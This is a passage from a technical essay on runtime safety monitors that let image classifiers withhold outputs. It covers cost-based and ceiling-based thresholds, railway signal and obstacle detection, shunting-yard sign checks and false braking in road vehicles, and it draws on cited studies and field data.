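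The first set of figures also supports a firmer conclusion than Guerin and colleagues draw, namely that the auto-encoder monitor gives a larger Safety Gain than the monitor with classifier features at the same Availability Cost. The monitor with classifier features withheld 23% of the wrong outputs and 23% of the correct ones, as random withholding would. The auto-encoder monitor withheld 57% of the wrong outputs and 45% of the correct ones. Applying it to a random half of the images would lower its Availability Cost to about 0.154, the same as the other monitor's, and its Safety Gain would be about 0.093, compared with the other monitor's 0.074. Its Availability Cost is higher in the table because it was run at a stricter operating point.

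The second definition has a more basic problem, which is that it ignores the classifier and treats all normal images as safe, although this network misclassified 21% of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which the monitor that was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not the best at catching errors. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one. Monitors have improved since then, but it is still worth comparing them with random withholding.

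In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, withholding an output can be dangerous. When a drone over a city loses track of its position, its software searches an image from the onboard camera for a circular landing area without roads or buildings. A monitor examines each candidate area again at full resolution and rejects it if any pixel appears to show a road or building. If no candidate remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

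The test used 70 images and five kinds of artificial damage, which made 420 images in total. Guerin and colleagues did not calculate an Availability Cost because safety is the only aim of an emergency landing. They measured the other two in different ways:

| Method | SG | RH | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the unsafe candidates that the monitor rejects | 0.805 | 0.195 | 81% |
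| Compare the landing places chosen with and without the monitor | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% |

The first method ignores good landing areas that the monitor rejects, but the second includes them because a drone that loses its only good option may land on a road. Guerin and colleagues note that the Safety Gain can then be negative. Their simulation of a car braking for a pedestrian also gave a much less favourable result when they counted accidents instead of detection errors.

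The simple count is a reasonable approximation for a train that can stop safely, but it is misleading where stopping is dangerous, such as in a tunnel during a fire.

### The runway monitors on damaged images

Dario and colleagues used the three measures in their April 2026 study of runway detection. In the test on undamaged images described earlier, all three monitors together had an Availability Cost of 0.311. They withheld 48% of the wrong outputs and 39% of the correct ones. Withholding the same number of outputs at random would have caught 41% of the wrong ones.

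The results for damaged images look far better at first. These are for the monitor that compares four simple image properties with the training data:

| Damage | SG | RH | AC | Share of outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 40% |
| Moderate fog | 0.199 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 79% |
| Heavy fog | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 95% |
| Slightly too bright | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 81% |
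| Much too bright | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 100% |
| Slightly out of focus | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 34% |
| Moderately out of focus | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 100% |

Wherever the Residual Hazard is 0, SG and AC add up to about 1, so the monitor rejected almost every image. In light and moderate fog, it withheld a slightly larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones. It detected the fog but did not identify which images the network would get wrong.

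Such a high rejection rate can still be useful, because the network was wrong on 29% of images in heavy fog and 20% of undamaged ones. Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable because such damage is rare in practice, but this depends on the operational profile. If a signal monitor behaved in the same way and 1% of green signals were in heavy fog, the system would give no output at 0.94% of green signals for this reason alone, almost 40 times the limit of 0.025%.

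The check for model error did worse than chance on the noisiest images, where it withheld 46% of the few correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the comparison with the training data first and using the check for model error on the images that pass. A single curve of U against A for all conditions would not show this poor performance, so developers should also plot a separate curve for each important condition.

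### Deriving a threshold from costs

Chow's rule selects a point on the curve by assigning a loss to each outcome. In its basic form, an error has a loss of 1 and giving no output has a loss of c, which is less than 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the optimal system outputs the most probable class only if its probability is above 1 − c. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* gives the general version, which is to withhold the output whenever its expected loss exceeds the loss from giving no output.

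The general version also works for unequal errors. Let p be the probability that the signal is red, given the image. The system has three options, with these expected costs:

- "Green" costs p · C_u, where C_u is the cost of an unsafe output.
- "Red" costs (1 − p) · C_s, where C_s is the cost of a safe-side error.
- No output costs C_a.

"Green" is cheaper than silence only if p · C_u < C_a, which gives the limit:

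p < C_a / C_u

If an unsafe output is 10,000 times as bad as a missing one, the system should output "green" only when the probability of red is below 1/10,000, or 0.0001. In the invented table, this threshold has the lowest total harm when each missing output counts as 1 and each unsafe output as 10,000. The total per million signals is 5 × 10,000 + 208,800 = 258,800, compared with 488,800 at a threshold of 0.001.

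The same comparison determines when to output "red". If a safe-side error is twice as bad as a missing output, the system should output "red" when p is above 0.5 and give no output when p is between 10⁻⁴ and 0.5. If the two are equally bad, "red" is never worse than no output, so the system should output "red" for every doubtful signal. Withholding an output is worthwhile only if the rest of the system can respond usefully, for example by trying the next image.

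*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) gives a check on the chosen costs. Silence must not cost more than the average cost of always answering "red" or of always answering "green". If 10% of signals are red and the costs are as above, always answering "red" costs 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per signal and always answering "green" costs 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. Silence costs 1, which is less than either, so the chosen costs pass the check.

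The cost of silence may also depend on the true class, since a missing output delays a train only at a green signal. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images*, work with a cost table that makes this distinction. It comes from a public contest on inspecting welds:

| System's decision | Weld is good | Weld is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| Defective | 30 | 26.4 |
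| Unsure | 20 | 41 |

These costs imply that the system should accept a weld if the probability of a defect is below 0.66%, declare it defective if the probability is above 41%, and ask a person in between. Chen and Zeng also multiplied the cost of "unsure" by ten. Asking a person then costs at least 200, while declaring a weld defective costs at most 30, so the system should never ask a person.

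Chow's rule minimises the expected cost only if the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. Chen and Zeng measured the consequences with two versions of the same network. They trained one in the ordinary way and gave defective welds extra weight when training the other, because there were 45 good welds for each defective one. These are the average costs per weld:

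| Decision method | Ordinary training | Ordinary, "unsure" × 10 | Weighted training | Weighted, "unsure" × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 33.9 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cost rule | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Conformal prediction | 8.0 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| Conformal prediction, then cost rule | 9.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The cost rule greatly reduced the cost for the ordinary network, which missed half of the defects on its own. The other network found 91% of the defects, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, and the cost rule gave a worse result than using no rule. Conformal prediction, with a separate threshold for each class, ignores costs, so its total cost became high when the cost of asking a person was high. The combined method applies the cost rule only when conformal prediction does not settle on a single class, and it avoided the worst results in both situations.

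Calibrating the probabilities with temperature scaling led to higher costs under the cost rule in all eight situations that Chen and Zeng compared, probably because the many good welds largely determined the correction. A developer who wants to use a limit of 10⁻⁴ would therefore have to test the probabilities near that value directly.

### Setting a ceiling on U

Costs are also hard to determine in advance, which *AI, Meet Human* (2024) calls the major drawback of this approach. Developers can instead set a ceiling on U and choose the threshold that gives the lowest A while keeping U below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.005%, they would choose the threshold of 0.001 in the invented table, where U is 0.004% and A is 8.88%. They should compare the ceiling with the upper confidence limit for U, not the observed rate. For 40 unsafe outputs in a million signals, this limit is about 0.0052%,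 so they would have to use a slightly stricter threshold or test more signals.

Unlike Chow's rule, this method needs the scores only to rank outputs, so miscalibration does no harm as long as the ranking is good.

The two methods also respond differently when the classifier or its operating conditions change. Suppose a new version of the classifier halves the number of unsafe outputs at every threshold. Under a ceiling, the developers can relax the threshold and use the whole improvement to deliver more outputs. Under fixed costs, the limit on p stays at 10⁻⁴ and at least part of the improvement lowers the risk to passengers. On a foggier line, U can rise under fixed costs, whereas developers using a ceiling must withhold more outputs.

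*AI, Meet Human* describes a third approach, which fixes the minimum share of outputs that the system must deliver. Choosing this share is easier than choosing a cost, but the approach sets no limit on U, so it is unsuitable as the only rule for a safety function. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a separate limit for each class on how often the classifier gives no output. A railway operator could use such limits to restrict missing outputs at green signals but not at red ones.

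A ceiling on risk can be unattainable. Chen and Zeng also tried a method that aims to keep the expected risk below a chosen value, and found that it often could not do so and tended to answer "unsure" too often. They regard this as a limitation of the method. For a safety function, though, answering "unsure" often is arguably the right response when a classifier cannot meet its ceiling, and the developers learn that they need a better classifier.

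Small samples add to the difficulty. The calibration data in the main welding experiments contained only 49 defective welds. Even if a system had missed none of them, the upper 95% limit for its miss rate would have been about 6%.

### Comparing classifiers by cost

A cost table can also help developers choose between classifiers. In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) used tabular data about failures, network intrusions and errors to test classifiers that can withhold outputs. Ranking the classifiers by cost, including the cost of withheld outputs, often led to a different choice than ranking them by standard measures. They conclude that developers should not evaluate a classifier in isolation from the system that uses it.

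Standard measures differ from a cost-based ranking partly because they assign costs implicitly. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines three measures for cases where nobody has specified the costs, and shows how they relate to families of cost functions. One of them, classification quality, is how often the system makes the right decision, either delivering a correct output or withholding a wrong one.

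For the 10,000 signals in the earlier test, classification quality is 99% without the monitor. With the monitor, the system delivers 9,600 correct readings and withholds 85 wrong ones, so classification quality drops to 96.85%. A developer who relied on this measure would reject the monitor, even though it removes 90% of the unsafe outputs. The measure gives the same weight to withholding a correct reading as to reading a red signal as green, which few people would accept if it were stated explicitly.

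### Whether safety should have a price

Cost-based thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that weighing deaths against minutes of delay is unavoidable, though critics object that nobody should do it. Only a system that never outputs "green" has a U of exactly zero, and it would never let a train move. Every other threshold accepts some risk in return for availability. Developers who choose 0.001 because of a ceiling have implicitly decided to withhold at most 1,000 outputs to prevent one unsafe output. Stating the costs lets other people examine that decision.

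This reply shows that a price exists, but not that a cost calculation should determine the risk. Suppose each needless stop on a busy line delays twice as many passengers as on a quiet one. The cost of giving no output doubles, so Chow's rule doubles the permitted probability of red, and people on the busy line face a greater risk because stopping their trains delays more passengers. The railway also saves money by exposing other people to injury. A ceiling derived from the tolerable hazard rate prevents both problems, and the developers can still use costs to justify a stricter threshold.

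The objection also depends on missing outputs affecting only punctuality. In the earlier example of degraded working, one in 100,000 needless stops led to a hazardous mistake by staff. If such a mistake is as serious as an unsafe output and each missing output causes a stop, a missing output does on average 1/100,000 as much harm as an unsafe one, even if delay counts for nothing. The threshold should then not go below 10⁻⁵ under Chow's rule, because withholding more outputs would create more danger than it prevents. Where this effect is large, a railway may be unable to reach its safety target by withholding outputs alone.

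### Testing the threshold on new data

When developers choose a threshold because it did well on a dataset, its results on that dataset will overstate its performance in service, because some of its success there was luck.

Suppose a team tests 20 monitor designs on 30,000 red signals, and each design lets through an average of one unsafe output per 10,000 red signals. Each design has a 5% chance of passing the test without an unsafe output. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one design passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team would probably find a design that appears to meet the limit with 95% confidence, although none of the designs meets it. Testing that design on 30,000 new red signals would reveal at least one unsafe output 95% of the time.

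Moving a single threshold according to a rule fixed in advance does less damage. If the developers set it just strict enough to withhold every unsafe output among n red signals, the upper 95% limit of 3/n remains valid, for the same reason that conformal prediction works. But the observed rate of zero is too low, since on average the system will misread one in n + 1 new red signals. Most teams also adjust other things, such as the features or the training, and the limit then no longer holds.

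Chen and Zeng used a sound procedure. They randomly split their calibration data in half, calculated thresholds on one half, compared settings on the other, and kept the test data out of both steps. Ferreira and colleagues likewise kept their benchmark data separate from the data used to build or validate the monitors.

The parts also have to differ enough from each other. Dario and colleagues assigned whole runways to either training or validation, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would leak information. For signals, developers should put all images of the same signal in one part, and preferably use different days and trains for each part too.

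A monitor's rejection rate in use can differ from the rate its threshold was set to give. Guerin and colleagues set both of their CIFAR-10 monitors to reject 30% of the training images. In the test, which included the altered images, one rejected 23% and the other 49%. An operator who had planned for no output 30% of the time would have overestimated the rate for the first monitor and underestimated it for the second.

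A new version of the classifier also needs a new test of the threshold. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that improving a vehicle's learned controller can make its safety monitor less effective. The same could happen with a classifier that reads signals. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 unsafe outputs, and retraining eliminates 15 of those 18 but neither of the two it missed, the monitor's coverage falls from 90% to 60%. U with the monitor stays the same because the two missed outputs remain, so the train is no safer even though the classifier has improved.

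## Railway signal reading and obstacle detection

When a classifier on a railway gives no output, the equipment that receives its output determines how much delay results and whether the missing output is harmless.

### How a train reacts to silence

Railway equipment tolerates a few missing messages and normally keeps using the last valid one until a time limit runs out. It then defaults to the most restrictive case, which for a signal is red, and the train stops.

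The longer the railway tolerates a gap in the classifier's output, the farther the train travels on an old reading. In the earlier example with 10 frames per second, the train stopped after five frames without an output, or half a second. At 120 km/h it travels 17 metres in that time. If the railway allowed five seconds to avoid needless stops, the train could travel 167 metres, and the classifier would have to read every signal that much earlier. Only an old "green" is a problem, because the equipment can safely keep an old "red" indefinitely.

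A driverless train can also respond without stopping. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the German safe.trAIn project by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, says that in conditions such as extreme weather or poor visibility, the train may have to slow down or continue under human supervision before it has to give up automatic operation altogether. Slowing down greatly shortens the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. A train that needs 1,000 metres to stop from 120 km/h needs about 250 metres from 60 km/h, so at the lower speed it could keep running in fog that limits the camera to 300 metres.

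Obstacle detection differs from signal reading in one important respect. A signal stands at a known place, so a train with a map can notice that a reading is missing. Nobody knows where the next obstacle will be, and on most journeys there is none. The detector therefore has to report "clear" in every cycle, and the outcomes are:

| The track is | Output "obstacle" | Output "clear" | Fault message, or nothing in time |
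|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | correct output | unsafe output | absent output |
| Clear | safe-side error (false stop) | correct output | absent output |

A detector that overlooks a person on the track is not silent in this sense. Its output is "clear", and the train keeps going.

### A risk assessment for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how often a camera-based detector on a driverless freight train would report a clear track when it is blocked. They accepted at most 10⁻⁷ such errors per hour, the highest rate allowed under SIL 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They limited the assessment to speeds up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

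The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, and each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and a fault if the two disagree for some time. A voter compares the three modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. Any one of the six channels can therefore stop the train, and an obstacle goes unreported only if all six miss it.

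To estimate how often the neural network misses obstacles, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a method based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every type of coupon:

1. Divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually turn into the other without the network's output changing on the way.
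2. Draw random images of real obstacles from a large database until every class has come up at least once. Repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.
3. Suppose that there is one more type of obstacle, with probability p_u, which the network misses. Calculate how many images it takes to meet every type, including this one, with high probability.
4. Draw that many images. If the missed type does not appear, conclude with the corresponding confidence that the network has no such gap.

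They prefer this to counting misses, which takes a very large sample when errors are rare. But their method cannot reduce the number of images needed. By the zero-failure rule, meeting the missed type at least once with 95% probability takes about 3/p_u images, even if the tester ignores the other classes. Developers might still use the classes to find which kinds of obstacle the training data lacks. Neither method can discover an obstacle that is missing from the database.

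Gleirscher and colleagues report no such test on a trained network. For the calculation they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, citing published results that suggested neither type of channel could get below 2% at the time. The rest is multiplication:

- Both channels of a module miss the obstacle: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- With an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, or 1/12 per hour: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ / 12 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

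This is about 290 times better than the limit. The figure for one module comes from a model that also includes faults in sensors, communication and voters, but these hardly affected the result. By the same calculation, a single module would give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, over 1,000 times the limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its inputs. Nearly all of the calculated safety therefore depends on the assumption that the six channels fail independently.

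### Independence in fog and darkness

Separate cameras, boards and power supplies make a shared hardware fault unlikely. For the recognition software, Gleirscher and colleagues propose using an algorithm to mark the pixels that were essential for each channel's decision, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two channels' essential pixels are independent. If the pixels are independent, they conclude that the channels' misses are too.

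This does not follow. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both overlook a dark object on a dark background. And if both correctly detect a person, both should rely on the pixels that show the person, so two good channels would probably fail the test. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both will miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles, and a test of that size would easily reveal a strong dependence. No realistic test could do the same for all six channels, which would all miss the same obstacle only about four times in a billion if they were independent.

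Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera at once. They argue that the sensors can detect these conditions, because dense fog produces successive images without discernible shapes, and driving snow or sand looks like white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, so that the system gives no output instead of an unsafe one, and the train makes an emergency stop.

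The argument is plausible for fog so dense that the camera sees nothing. In lighter fog, the nearest stretch of track is still visible and the images keep changing, so nothing triggers a fault report, yet an obstacle 500 metres away may be invisible to all six cameras. Darkness, which the paper does not list as a common cause, has the same effect. The headlights produce a sharp image of the nearest track, but an unlit tree beyond their range does not appear in it.

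In the runway tests described earlier, the monitor that compared images with the training data likewise withheld far fewer outputs in light fog than in heavy fog.

Slight dependence between the channels is enough to exceed the limit. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in light fog or darkness, and that each channel misses half of these and 3.5% of the others. Each channel's average miss rate is still about 4%, but all six now miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, of cases. This gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, which is 130 times the limit and about 38,000 times the published figure, even though the channels still fail independently in these conditions. To meet the limit, all six may miss the same obstacle no more than once in about 830,000 cases.

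Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and LiDAR to reduce the hazard rate further. Given these figures, other kinds of sensors are probably necessary to reach the limit at all. The researchers also point out an obstacle to approval, which is that the railway standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They would therefore base approval on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

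The assessment does not measure availability. Its model includes only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it cannot represent a false alarm on a clear track. In practice the design is prone to false alarms, because a single channel can stop the train. If the operator accepts one needless stop per 500 hours, as in the earlier example, each channel can raise a false alarm at most once per 3,000 hours, unless the channels' false alarms tend to coincide. Emergency stops in fog would also count towards the operator's limit.

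### Checking signs in a shunting yard

In a shunting yard, where staff sort wagons and assemble trains, the unsafe output is a classification that falsely gives permission to move. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) covers three German signs. Sh0 means stop, Sh1 means the track is free, and Wn7 also permits movement. All three show two semicircles and differ only in their angle.

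A neural network, YOLOv8, detects the signs and passes the image and each sign's class and position to a runtime monitor. The monitor, which has no learned component, looks for two separate shapes that fall within a set size range and have similar areas and angles. It then compares their angle with the one expected for the class: 0° for stop, 45° for "track free" and 90° for Wn7, each with a tolerance of 18°. If the network mistakes an upright stop sign for "track free", the angle is wrong by about 45° and the monitor withholds the detection. The rules were kept simple because simple rules may be possible to verify formally, though Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified their prototype. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 for the network, so it should cause few late outputs.

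For the test, they took a small number of sign pictures, altered them with noise, blur, scaling, mirroring and changes in brightness, and pasted them onto images filmed from trains. This produced 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of the network:

| Network | False detections, without → with monitor | Correct detections, without → with monitor | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
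| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 14.9% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 14.8% |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10.0% |

The monitor withheld more than 99.9% of the false detections, far more than most of the general-purpose monitors described earlier. It did better because its designers knew exactly what the signs look like and could write a rule describing them, which would be impossible for every object that might lie on a track.

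The figures do not give U, because Roßbach and Leuschel count false detections of all three signs together. At least one of the five remaining false detections was a false stop sign, which is a safe-side error. The 43,638 signs are also far from independent trials, since they all come from a few originals.

Recall, the share of signs that the system detects, is the closest measure to availability. It fell from 52–61% to 47–52%. The system therefore gave no output for about half of the signs, mostly because the network had missed them before the monitor ran. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other safety measures, which are important because a train may not stop if the system misses a stop sign.

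### When withholding an output is dangerous

In the follow-up study, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to the train. They first described the steering system in B, a formal language that railways have long used for safety-critical software, and verified that the system is safe if perception is perfect. They then connected this model to the real network and the real monitor. At each step, the simulation picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and passed it to the network to read. Signals could change while the train was approaching.

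They also added a safety shield, which uses a map of the signals. The train ignores detections at places without a signal, and stops if it detects no signal where the map shows one. Each row of the table summarises 500 simulated journeys, with the distance in the model's own units:

| Shield | Monitor checks | Distance travelled | Journeys without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | nothing | 6.4 | 100% |
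| No | all but stop signals | 6.1 | 100% |
| No | all signals | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | nothing | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | all but stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | all signals | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The study uses the distance to measure availability. In the first row, every journey was safe, but the network detected a stop signal that was not there and the train halted almost at once. A safety measure alone would not reveal this failure.

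With the shield in place, applying the monitor to all signals raised the share of journeys with dangerous situations from 17% to 37%. Gruteser and colleagues traced the increase to correct detections that the monitor withheld. Typically, the train reads a signal that permits movement, which satisfies the shield. The signal then changes to stop. The network reads the change correctly, but the monitor rejects the reading, so the train runs past the signal on the old permission.

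The earlier rule that withholding more outputs can never raise U therefore holds for the classifier's outputs but not necessarily for the train's behaviour. If the receiver keeps acting on an old "green", a withheld "red" has the same effect as an unsafe output, and the formula needs another term:

new U = U · (1 − C) + R

R is the probability that the monitor withholds a correct "red" and the train proceeds anyway. A railway can reduce R by letting permissions expire, or by exempting "stop" readings from the monitor, since these are never unsafe. The exemption brought the share of safe journeys back to 80.4%, which is too close to 82.8% to tell apart with 500 journeys. It works only in combination with the map, because without the shield, false "stop" readings that bypassed the monitor halted the train again.

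The monitor also reduced correct detections far more than the earlier test had suggested. With the shield, they fell from 9,155 to 2,094, a loss of about three quarters, although the train travelled only an eighth less far. The loss had been 10% to 15% on the generated images with pasted signs, so a developer who planned for delays from that test would have greatly underestimated them. Gruteser and colleagues mention that the monitor had particular trouble confirming correct stop signals in some scenes.

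Among the configurations in which the train made progress, even the best led to a dangerous situation in about one journey in six. Gruteser and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect network and the signals it still missed. They present the method as a way to find such weaknesses early.

### What safe.trAIn concluded

The safe.trAIn project on driverless regional trains, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, set a target of missing at most 1% of obstacles. Meller and colleagues relate this target to a 1993 estimate that drivers err with a probability of 1%, and equate it with SIL 2. As shown earlier, whether it matches SIL 2 depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. The project found that regional trains meet a dangerous one less than once a year, which is roughly rare enough for the target to correspond to SIL 2.

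The project's direct link between a test metric and a safety requirement is an equation:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

By the zero-failure rule, a tester can demonstrate the target with about 300 encounters without a miss, which is feasible on a test track with dummies. But each encounter has to be a whole approach, not one image, so Zeller specifies that testers should evaluate recall on a set of scenarios. These scenarios also have to match the operational profile.

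Obstacle detection also requires a definition of what counts as an obstacle. The project divided the area ahead of the train into an observation zone, a warning zone and a danger zone, where any object triggers an immediate reaction. The operator lists which objects the train must react to and which it may ignore. These choices determine whether braking for a person beside the track is a correct output or a false stop.

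Recall does not measure false stops, since a detector that always reports an obstacle has a recall of 100%. The project also measured precision, the share of reported obstacles that are real, but the final report's account of the tests gives no value for recall or precision. Precision would be hard to interpret anyway, because it depends on how common obstacles are. Suppose a train runs for 5,000 hours a year, stops for one real obstacle and makes ten needless stops, as many as the operator in the earlier example accepts. The detector's precision in service is 1/11, or 9%. In a test where half of the scenes contain an obstacle, the same detector could achieve more than 99%.

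Meller and colleagues give no other availability measure. The project dropped its planned analysis of reliability, availability and maintainability because the type and number of sensors varied too much with the operator's requirements and the surroundings for a valid assessment.

They did take the trade-off into account when they combined the sensors. The system has both cameras and LiDAR, with learned and conventional detectors, so darkness should affect it less than six cameras. It can require one sensor to see an object (OR) or several (AND). Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of obstacles and raise a false alarm once every 100 hours, independently of each other:

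| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | every 100 hours |
| OR | 0.25% | every 50 hours |
| AND | 9.75% | very rare |

Only the OR rule meets the 1% target, and it doubles the false alarms. The project's system combines the two rules for balance, but Meller and colleagues publish no figures for the combination.

To cover what recall does not, the project compiled a list of 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. Engineers break each concern down into checkable requirements, usually with a metric and a threshold. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because it may not be clear how a concern affects the safety of the whole system. A better robustness score is presumably an improvement, but nobody can calculate how much it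 lowers U.

Zeller and Schnitzer also name four concerns that the project could not show to be under control: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in unusual situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. All four affect the probabilities discussed here. For example, simulated encounters cannot simply count towards the 300 until someone closes the gap between synthetic and real data. The prototype combines the uncertainties of its detectors, although Zeller describes this part as partially implemented. The project did not show that the combined values are accurate enough to serve as estimates of u(x).

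Assessors from the TÜV testing organisations found the approach plausible and traceable, but had reservations because the system was only a prototype. TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland were all partners in the project, so this was not an outside review. Meller and colleagues write that such a safety case has to use relative instead of absolute evidence, and that EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, recommends against using AI.

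### False stops in trials

Trials on real lines could supply the missing availability figures. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners have shown fully automated operation to be technically possible on ordinary railway infrastructure. Their project, AutomatedTrain, built partly on safe.trAIn's description of operating conditions. Technical feasibility does not establish how often a train stops unnecessarily, and no trial of driverless or remotely supervised trains in 2026 seems to have published a rate of these false stops.

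A false-stop rate would be quick to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a train makes at most one false stop per 500 hours, an operator needs 1,500 hours without a false stop, or about 5,250 hours with five. These hours can come from trains with drivers, using the "shadow mode" that Zeller and Schnitzer mention, in which the AI runs during normal operation without controlling the train. The operator could log each time the detector would have braked and check the recordings afterwards. Missed obstacles take much longer to count. If each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, 300 encounters would take a single train 300 years and 1,000 trains almost four months.

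## Road vehicles

A train can usually brake and wait when a reading is missing, because the signalling system keeps other trains at a distance. A car on a busy road has other vehicles close behind it, and their drivers do not expect it to stop for no visible reason. Hard braking can therefore cause a rear-end collision.

A car also has less time to try a gentler response. At 50 km/h it travels 28 metres in two seconds, so its software often cannot wait for a clearer image. Errors on the safe side have the same effect as missing outputs. If a detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car brakes suddenly, which can injure people.

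### The hazard of silence

On a road, U alone does not describe the danger. Let r_u, r_a and r_s be the probabilities that an unsafe output, an absent output and a safe-side error lead to a collision. With S as the probability of a safe-side error, the probability of a collision per input is:

H = U · r_u + A · r_a + S · r_s

The term A · r_a is the hazard from the classifier giving no output. It is close to zero for a train, apart from the risks of degraded working, but for a car it depends on what the car does without an output.

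Suppose an obstacle detector makes a million decisions, of which 200 are unsafe outputs, and one in ten of these leads to a collision. Developers compare two thresholds for a monitor. The moderate one withholds 180 unsafe outputs and 5,000 correct ones, and the strict one withholds 198 and 50,000. If the car brakes hard whenever it has no output, one stop in 1,000 ends in a rear-end collision. If it slows down gently, the figure is one in 100,000. Leaving out safe-side errors, and assuming that both reactions avoid the obstacle, the expected numbers of collisions are:

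| Monitor | From unsafe outputs | From hard braking | Total, hard braking | Total, gentle slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 0.7 |

If the car reacts by braking hard, the strict monitor makes it two and a half times as dangerous as without a monitor, even though U is 100 times lower. If it slows gently instead, the strict monitor is the safest choice. Developers therefore have to choose the threshold and the car's reaction together.

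A monitor reduces collisions only if the share of withheld outputs that were unsafe exceeds r_a / r_u. In the hard-braking example, this ratio is 1%. The share is 3.5% for the moderate monitor and 0.4% for the strict one.

### Field data on false braking and missed detections

Drivers' complaints give a rough idea of how often needless braking ends in a crash. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, closed a four-year investigation of sudden slowing in 695,000 Tesla cars. The slowing occurred while driver assistance was controlling the speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA has also investigated false activations of automatic emergency braking in the Honda Insight, Passport, CR-V and Accord.

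| Vehicles | Reported incidents | Reported crashes | Crashes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2022 | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4% |

Neither the Tesla incidents nor the Honda complaints are a random sample. If the Tesla incidents were, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of about one crash per 8,600 incidents. Drivers who crash are presumably more likely to complain than drivers who are only frightened, so the Honda percentages are probably too high.

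The severity of the braking may explain part of the difference. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds without stopping, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so the Tesla record is weak evidence about driverless cars.

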